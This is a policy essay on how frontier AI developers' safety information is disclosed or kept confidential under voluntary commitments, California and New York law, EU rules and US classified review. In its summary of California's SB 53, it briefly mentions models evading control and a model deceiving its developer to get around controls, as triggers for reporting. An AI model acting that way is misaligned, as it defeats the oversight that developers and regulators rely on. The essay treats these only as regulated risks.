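# Confidential Oversight of Frontier AI and Public Accountability

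## What regulators learn about AI models and who else can see it

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, hold nearly all of the detailed information about what those models can do and how they fail. Governments have begun to collect some of it through risk assessments, test results and reports of serious incidents. Laws, contracts or classification keep much of this from the public, and people disagree about how much governments and companies should publish. A test result that helps an engineer fix a weak system can also help an attacker, but a regulator that withholds the result also withholds evidence of whether it did its job.

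A single piece of information about AI models can have many audiences. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

Both companies let only some of their staff see the findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that two US government bodies had been hearing privately about fast progress in this area since the summer. They were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief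 technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call to replace older encryption faster. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) does not report whether the signatories outside the AI laboratories had seen any of the mathematics.

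The public learned least. On December 2, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part three days later. They referred only to "the US government", which leaves open whether any member of Congress knew, and they mentioned no outside evaluator. They also wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but only a small group can check this because the companies are withholding the exact discovery timelines.

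Anthropic has disclosed other findings of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. The difference between the July post and the December silence seems to be whether a live system depends on the broken mathematics.

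### Six kinds of information

The case for secrecy varies a good deal with the kind of information. Safety plans state which risks a developer would consider intolerable and what it will do if a model comes near them. These plans are the easiest to publish because they are general. Test results record what a model did when evaluators tried to draw out dangerous behavior, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Accounts of safeguards describe how the developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, and protects its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, so a detailed account would be useful to a thief. Incident reports cover what went wrong and, under some proposals, what nearly did.

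Assessments of internal use cover what a model does inside the company, possibly long before any release. Outsiders have no product to test at that stage, so a filing may be the only evidence anyone outside the company ever gets. Tests of models at this stage revealed the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

Regulators also produce their own information about which models they reviewed, what standard they applied and what they decided. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and cannot say why officials keep it quiet, though he thinks the policy itself is sensible. His account is the best available description of the practice, but it is hard to test because he names no sources,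 models or dates for these decisions.

Keeping the review criteria secret needs its own justification. A company's filing may contain something an attacker or competitor could use, which is a reason to withhold the filing but not obviously a reason to withhold the criteria officials used to judge it. A company that cannot see the criteria cannot tell whether the government treated a rival more gently, and a legislator who cannot see them cannot tell whether the agency applied any. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the reasons behind particular decisions than for the legal basis for the reviews, the procedure, or the number of models officials have stopped. If a government announced that it had stopped a model because of what the model could do to a particular cipher, it would be telling foreign intelligence services where to look, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials already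 fear China might steal the work.

### Accountability and publication

Arguments for publishing usually appeal to accountability, a word with many meanings. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it narrowly, which makes the arguments easier to check. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

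Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition can also apply to companies. Applying it to them shows that accountability can work in private. In the cryptography case, the companies informed the US government and consulted closely with it, and the administration asked them to pause this line of work, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. These exchanges included informing, debating and judging, with at least a hint of consequences. It is less clear that the companies were obliged to give an account. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed duties, but a company free to give any account it likes is not accountable, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much freedom these companies had.

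Accountability looks weaker one level up. In a democracy, Bovens argues, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to agencies, and each answers to whoever delegated to it. Everyone in the middle of the chain is therefore both a forum and an actor. The NSA judges the developers, but it also owes an account of how it judged them to its superiors and Congress, and through them to voters. If it keeps the existence of its decisions secret from those above it, the chain of accountability breaks, even if the agency handled the companies well.

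Bovens argues that openness is a prerequisite for accountability because it may give forums the information they need. But it does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinize the actor. A developer that posts a long safety report on its website has been transparent, but whether it has been accountable depends on whether somebody can make it answer questions about the report.

One of Bovens's own examples complicates the point, though. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents responded by moving their children or complaining, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Publication can apparently change behavior just because someone might read the report, but evidence is needed to tell whether it does so for AI developers.

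Bovens also distinguishes three purposes of accountability, which secrecy damages unequally. The first is to prevent abuse of power, and a court or an inspector with security clearance can do a fair amount of that in secret. The second is to let citizens control those who govern in their name, which is much harder if citizens do not know what the government decided. The third is learning. A public process teaches others in the same position what works and what people expect of them, so if only the NSA learns about a mistake, a developer that has yet to make it cannot learn from it.

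*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends combining publication requirements with third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events after release, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Because companies write their own published accounts, the other measures put someone else in a position to contradict them.

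### The Seoul commitment

The best-known attempt to say what developers should publish is voluntary. At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from the United States and China, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and publish a safety framework covering all this. Paragraph VII commits them to being publicly transparent about how they carry out these promises, except where that would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the ...". They should still give "trusted actors", including their home governments, more detailed information that they cannot publish, "as appropriate".

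The sentence is unclear about whether the test of proportion applies to both exceptions, increased risk and commercial information, or only to the second. If it applies only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything whose publication would increase risk even slightly, however great the benefit. If it applies to both, the company must weigh a small risk against the benefit of disclosure. The text does not settle this, and no one else is appointed to do so, since each company applies the exceptions to itself. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* pointed out at once how far the exceptions limit the promise.

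The commitments also define "home government" narrowly, as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. An American developer can therefore satisfy this part of the commitments by informing only the US government. What the UK or the EU learns then depends on their own laws or on whether the US government chooses to share the information.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tried to work out what paragraph VII would mean in practice before a large training run begins. He covers eight items: the expected training dates, the computing power, the data, the capability the company expects, the plan for monitoring the model during training, the location and ownership of the computing cluster, security measures, and who will evaluate the model and how much time they will have. His proposal for security is the clearest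 model for a compromise. A company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, and give its home government the details, such as which of five security levels it has reached. He sees little reason to withhold the evaluators' names, since companies tend to publish them after training anyway. He also doubts that keeping cluster locations secret achieves much, because the largest sites are becoming obvious and satellite images can show their power supply.

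He also explains why several modest facts can be more useful together. Training time, computing power and the amount of data should roughly predict a model's capability. If a company's capability forecast does not fit those three figures, a regulator or an outside researcher has grounds to ask why, which is the questioning that Bovens's definition calls for.

The paper is less helpful where companies object on commercial grounds. For five of the eight items, Belfield names the commercial cost and the social benefit and says they must be weighed against each other, but he does not weigh them. Early notice of training dates, for example, would help schools and job centers prepare but would also tell competitors when to expect a release, and the paper gives no way to decide which matters more. He is more definite about risk, saying that where full publication could increase it, only trusted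 actors should get the full information. In effect, he applies the test of proportion only to commercial information.

### Different disclosures for different recipients

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a more structured approach, an early design for sending different information to different recipients. They divide what a developer knows into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and the measures taken against those risks and harms. Information in the first category, such as architecture, training methods and upcoming training runs, would go only to government. Information in the other two would also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society.

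Other developers receive reports only if they contribute their own, which gives companies a reason to join and prevents free riding. Reports to competitors and experts can omit the developer's name, though Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may guess it from the tests described. Reports to government should include the name. Developers can also share evidence of a dangerous capability with some government agencies and not others.

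They admit that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave well is a safeguard, but it also helps the company build a capable product, so it belongs both in the category that rivals may see and in the one that they may not.

A more serious difficulty is how the scheme would treat the cryptography finding. Its cybersecurity appendix lists incidents in which a model discovers new vulnerabilities in cryptographic products, and evidence that a model can compromise cryptographic systems. Both fall under risks and harms, so competing developers and outside experts would receive them, while the list of cloud providers used in training would go only to government. Similarly, under the biology appendix, rivals and experts may see the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, but only officials may see the list of biology papers in its training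 data. The scheme sorts information mostly by how much a competitor would gain from it, and only weakly by how much harm it could do. Kolt and colleagues name information hazards as a challenge and want recipients to have strong security. That may be enough for a test score, but Anthropic or OpenAI probably would not have sent the mathematics of a live weakness to every participating company on those terms.

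The general public is not a recipient at all. Set against the six kinds of information, the two designs look like this:

| Kind of information | Seoul commitments | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Published | Government, contributing developers, independent experts |
| Test results | Public unless an exception applies | The same three |
| Accounts of safeguards | Public unless an exception applies | The same three |
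| Incident reports | No specific promise | The same three, near misses included |
| Assessments of internal use | Only as part of risk assessment before deployment | Training runs to government only; risk assessments to all three |
| Regulators' decisions and criteria | Not covered | Not covered |

The bottom row is understandably empty, since both designs concern what companies owe. Because of that gap, neither can fully answer the question of what the public should see.

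### The choices every regime makes

California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require reporting, while the US federal government relies heavily on classified review. Any oversight system has to specify what is released, to whom, when, and who decides.

The early designs left timing most open. Kolt and colleagues ask whether reports should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold, and whether government should be told before everyone else, but leave the answers to later work. Publication could also wait until a flaw is fixed, which might take a long time for the cryptography findings. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

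Seoul leaves each company to decide what to disclose. In the December case, the companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Both sides had an interest in the answer. The companies' products and reputations were involved, and the government had asked them to pause the work without telling the public.

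## Confidential filing under California, New York and European Union law

Laws in California, New York and the European Union divide what a developer writes into public documents and confidential filings, which the developer must give a regulator and the public cannot obtain by request. Many companies are subject to the laws of all three jurisdictions, so if the public can read more in one place than in another, the difference usually comes from the law.

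### What California developers publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more obligations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

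A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk on its website. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

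Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than its release. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basic product information such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require an outside evaluator. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages the risks, but a short explanation may be enough.

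The published documents carry more force because a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. This makes the framework enforceable, although a vague framework is hard to break.

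A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Giving someone access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is. The public can read the framework's general passage on internal use, but anything specific goes to the state in confidence.

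### What California keeps confidential

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies as critical, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers.

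The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that follow from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 probably fall outside the definition too, since there is no sign that they have harmed anyone.

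Findings like those could reach California through a different filing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office has no express power to demand the full assessment.

The law also protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, which may not silence or punish them for doing so. The new chapter does not list journalists as recipients, though California's older whistleblower law still applies.

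The act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask for state documents. The state constitution protects public access to official writings, so the Legislature had to justify the limit. It found, in Section 6, that releasing the information in these filings might endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident".

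The finding supports less secrecy than the exemption creates. If a filing may contain dangerous information, the state has reason to withhold the dangerous passages, but the exemption covers the whole document. The concern about an ongoing response fades once the response is over, but the exemption has no end date. Section 6 omits two other possible reasons for a blanket rule. Companies and employees may write more frankly if they know in advance that a records request cannot expose them, and an emergency agency may be badly placed to judge which sentence about a model would help an attacker. Elsewhere in the act, the Legislature found that as companies research their own technologies internally, public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier capabilities. The internal-use summaries will probably be the state's best regular source of that information. A developer may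 publish its own filing but is not required to.

Access within government also depends on the type of report. California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know". The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Sharing is at the officials' discretion, although CalMatters, a news site that covers California politics, reported that legislators and the Governor "will" receive the contents of incident reports.

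The list of documents that officials may pass on does not include the internal-use summaries. The anonymized annual reports that the Legislature will receive from 2027 cover incidents and employee reports, but not these summaries. Legislators could presumably demand them by other means, but the act gives them no way to learn, even in outline, what developers have told the state about unreleased models. In Bovens's terms, the developer answers to the Office of Emergency Services, but no particular body receives the office's account of how it used the summaries.

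Federal arrangements can reduce what California receives. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a federal contract could in principle override a duty to file. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, and the act does not then require the developer to send California a copy of the report. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no fine under the act if they fail to.

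### The amendments of September 2025

Much of this secrecy entered the bill shortly before it passed. The Assembly committee's analysis for its September 11, 2025 hearing lists thirteen changes, dated September 5, that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The previous text applied the public disclosure requirements to risk assessments for models in internal use. The amendments required the confidential summaries instead and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

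Each change can be defended on its own, but they matter more together. If the public cannot read a document, an auditor who can is the obvious substitute, because the auditor can report whether the company's account is accurate without revealing the document's contents. California dropped both the audit and public access to the assessments in the same week. SB 53 requires all the measures that the Governor's expert group had recommended combining except third-party evaluation. It is hard to judge how much the public lost, since developers would presumably have redacted the published assessments heavily.

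The amendments also reduced the information that reaches the state. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. Near misses in those categories do not have to be reported and therefore cannot appear in any public or confidential summary.

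According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), three business groups objected to the quarterly summaries even though they would be confidential. The groups argued that the summaries were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign adversaries might get them from the state. Anthropic supported the bill and listed the confidential summaries among its provisions.

### New York

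Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to file anything under it.

New York took its definitions and its publication requirements almost word for word from California. The differences are mostly in the filings, which go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Another law firm, DWT, points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The large developers will pay for the office.

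New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay the report by prolonging an investigation. The first reports will probably contain less because of the short deadline, and developers may amend them later. A developer that wants to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months needs the New York office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state.

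The New York office can share what it receives more freely than California's officials can. It may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending both to the Attorney General, who would bring any lawsuit against a developer. It may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security when deciding what to share, while California's officials must. New York also avoids the gap that federal standards could open in California, because a developer that reports under a federal standard must send New York a copy at the same time.

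New York's law, S. 8828, also exempts the filings from records requests, but its exemption for internal-use assessments cites the wrong section. The law clearly exempts incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law (Article 6 of the Public Officers Law). For internal-use assessments, it exempts reports made under section 1421, which covers the published frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to file internal-use summaries is in section 1422. The equivalent reference in California's law is correct, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty when they adapted the text and forgot to update the reference.

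Someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A court would more likely treat the reference as a drafting error, because the same act requires the office to let companies file these summaries confidentially and to restrict access to authorized staff. The legislature could settle the question by changing one number.

More importantly, New York's office has broader power to make rules than California's. California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations under SB 53 only to accept federal standards in place of the state's own. New York's office may make rules to implement the whole act, and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. The act gives information about an incident after the fact as one example, so a rule could require a developer to publish an account of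 an incident once it was over. California's permanent exemption does not provide for this. A developer might challenge a publication rule because "consider" is weaker than "impose", but Wiley reads the provision as part of the office's power to issue regulations, which seems the more natural reading.

New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses and principal owners. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The exemption from records requests does not mention these statements. The amended act has no equivalent to California's protection for employees who report risks, so New York will have no employee reports to keep confidential.

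According to DWT, both state laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration's effort to limit state regulation of AI.

### Model reports in the European Union

The EU collects much more than either state. Its AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, and those that don't sign must show it some other way. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

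The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to give the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it places a model on the market. In the report, the company must justify in detail its view that the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It must also describe its security measures and, in general terms, its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Signatories must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. By comparison, the summary that a large developer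 publishes in California before releasing a model can contain very little detail.

The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. If the US government classified some information about what an American company's model could do, the company would have to leave that information out of its European filing, and the AI Office would depend on the US government for it.

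European officials also receive reports of more kinds of incident. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, so the AI Office would learn of a theft that California's definition leaves out. The signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report that includes an analysis of the cause within 60 days.

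California and New York cover internal use better than the EU does. They require summaries on internal use whether or not the company ever releases the model. In the EU, a signatory must assess the risks of a model it keeps internal, but it has to produce a model report only when it puts the model on the market.

Under the EU's Measure 10.2, signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove passages to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish anything for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

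The EU condition that publication be necessary for dealing with risk matters more than the permission to remove passages. The listed purposes do not include public trust or helping citizens judge whether the AI Office does its job. A company could argue that a summary is unnecessary because the regulator already has the full report. An outside researcher could answer that publication helps to assess risk because independent experts find errors that officials miss. The wording allows both readings, and the company decides first. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a summary with every new model. Europeans can read these summaries online, so some of what they know about American models may come from California's requirement.

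Measure 10.2 does not cover incident reports, so the Code provides no public version of them.

### How Europe protects the filings

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers information that companies send to the AI Office under the Code. It requires the Commission and other authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, in order to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Officials can still release a document, or part of one, if doing so threatens none of these interests. This differs from the state exemptions, such as California's, which puts a whole class of documents beyond the reach of records requests. But the interests Article 78 protects are so broad that officials who want to refuse a request will usually find a ground for doing so.

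Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete the data when they no longer need them. This limits the damage from a leak or theft, but the Commission may have deleted a document by the time the public could safely read it. The Code partly makes up for this by having companies keep certain documentation for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, and incident records for at least five. Those copies belong to the company, however, and nobody can get them through a request for public documents.

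The European Union's most careful secrecy rules apply once the European Commission suspects a breach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, governs model evaluations and the proceedings that can end in a fine. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who fail to protect confidential information. The Commission may also require a company to switch off logs that would show how officials tested its model.

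When the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the evidence. It receives the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company can see the whole file unredacted, sometimes only on the Commission's premises, but may not tell the company what they read. In exceptional cases the Commission can still withhold a document.

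Article 9 of the regulation lets the Commission test claims of secrecy. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to say which parts are confidential, justify each claim, and provide a version others may read that briefly describes everything removed. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides that a claim is wrong, or that an overriding interest favors disclosure, it can announce that it will release the information and give the company a week to object.

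The EU has a procedure that makes a company justify each redaction. It applies to documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened, not to the model reports that companies file routinely. Its main purpose is to let accused companies defend themselves, and journalists and researchers have no right to start it. A journalist who wants a model report has to rely on Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents.

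### A test case from social media

The nearest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and report to the Commission. On September 26, 2023, Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, asked the Commission for X's risk assessment. The site AsktheEU published his request as *X's DSA risk assessment* (2023).

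The European Commission refused to give public access to the X risk report. In its *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that the Commission had relied on a general presumption that releasing such a report would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation of X. The Commission therefore did not examine the report itself to see whether it could release any of it. It later added the protection of an independent audit as a third reason, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

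X eventually published a redacted version of the report. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still recommended in November 2025 that the Commission assess the full document and aim for the widest possible access, including to passages X had redacted. The Commission did not follow the recommendation. On May 7, 2026, more than two and a half years after the request, she closed the case with a finding of maladministration. She cannot compel an EU institution to release a document, so the finding did not make the redacted passages public.

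EU courts have sometimes allowed institutions to presume that a whole class of documents should stay confidential. Anjinho found that the circumstances in those cases differed from those of DSA risk reports, because the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish these reports, with confidential information removed, within three months of receiving the results of an independent audit. This requirement makes it hard to presume that releasing the reports a little earlier would do harm.

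Only part of this argument would help someone who asked the Commission for a model report. The AI Act does not require model reports to be published, and Measure 10.2 makes even a summary conditional, so the Commission could more plausibly claim that legislators expected these documents to stay confidential. A model report may also describe the weak points of a safeguard or the results of a test on biological weapons, whereas X's report was about the effects of a social network. But Article 78 does not require the Commission to withhold everything, and large parts of a model report, such as the description of how the company decided to proceed, are unlikely to help an attacker. Anjinho's procedural point, that officials should read a document before they refuse to release it, applies fully to those parts.

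A refusal would also have more serious consequences. Fanta could eventually read most of what he wanted because the DSA required X to publish it. If the Commission refused to release a model report and the company decided that a summary was unnecessary, the public could not expect any later publication.

California officials can lawfully refuse a request for an incident report or internal-use summary without reading the document, a practice the Ombudsman criticized in Brussels. They can do so because the Legislature exempted all such documents from public records requests. The Legislature did at least make that choice openly, in a statute that anyone can read and a later legislature can change.

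The table shows where each document goes under the three regimes, with the DSA report for comparison.

| Document | Who receives it | Public version | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: safety framework and transparency report | Everyone, on the developer's website | The document itself, with permitted redactions | SB 53, section 22757.12; RAISE Act, section 1421 |
| California: incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized annual report from 2027 | SB 53, section 22757.13 |
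| California: internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services, staff with a need to know | None required | SB 53, sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 |
| California: employee report | Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Anonymized annual report from 2027 on those the Attorney General reviews | SB 53, section 22757.13; Labor Code, section 1107.1 |
| New York: incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized annual report from 2028; the office may consider adding more | RAISE Act, sections 1422 and 1429 |
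| New York: internal-use summary | The same office, authorized staff | None required | RAISE Act, section 1422, with the faulty reference to section 1421 |
| New York: disclosure statement | The same office | List of companies that have filed | RAISE Act, section 1428 |
| EU: safety framework and model report | AI Office | Summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Code of Practice, Measure 10.2; AI Act, Article 78 |
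| EU: serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None under the Code | Code of Practice, Commitment 9; AI Act, Article 78 |
| EU: evidence in proceedings against a company | Commission; the accused company in part, its outside advisers more fully | None required by the regulation | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Articles 8 and 9 |
| EU: platform risk report, for comparison | Commission and a national regulator | The report itself, after the audit, with confidential parts removed | Digital Services Act, Article 42 |

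## Classified review by the United States government

The federal government has no equivalent of the filing laws in California, New York and the European Union. It reviews frontier models under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and much of what it learns or decides is classified. California exempted whole kinds of document from records requests, whereas classification depends on officials' judgments about particular information, and those judgments determine what the public can see.

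### How classification works

President Obama set the current classification rules in Executive Order 13526, which appears in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Information must meet four conditions to be classified. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall within a category listed in the order, such as cryptology or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official must conclude that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

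Information is classified as Confidential if its release is expected to cause "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, the officials they designate and officials given the power by written delegation can classify something for the first time. Many more people extend existing classifications, because anyone who summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the new document. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it, but this rule creates no right that a court could enforce.

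A developer's measurements of its own model, made on its own computers, do not obviously meet the condition of government ownership or control, while the NSA's assessment of the same model plainly does. If the agency shares a classified assessment with the developer, the staff who receive it must protect it, and presumably could not repeat it in a confidential filing to California. Two documents with the same finding can therefore have different legal status, depending on who ran the test.

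To read classified information, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means the executive branch has determined that they need that specific information for government work. A cleared engineer at one AI company therefore has no right to see what the NSA concluded about a rival's model, and an independent researcher usually won't get a clearance.

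The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These prohibitions are hard for outsiders to use because they concern the official's purpose. Suppose a small developer loses customers because it cannot see a classified rule that its larger rivals have seen. The developer would have to show that officials classified the rule to restrain competition, not just that the secrecy had that effect.

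People who already hold the information are best placed to object to its classification. The order encourages them to challenge a classification they think improper, and they can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review or use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The official who classifies the information must set a date or event for declassification. The default is usually ten years and the maximum is usually 25. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a review classified for ten years would stay secret until long after it could affect any decision about the model.

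### The order of June 2, 2026

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to build a system for reviewing models before release. They had to consult several White House officials and the Department of Commerce in building it.

They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, with tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. That phrase could refer to choosing the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".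 Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this focus as part of a move away from AI safety and towards security.

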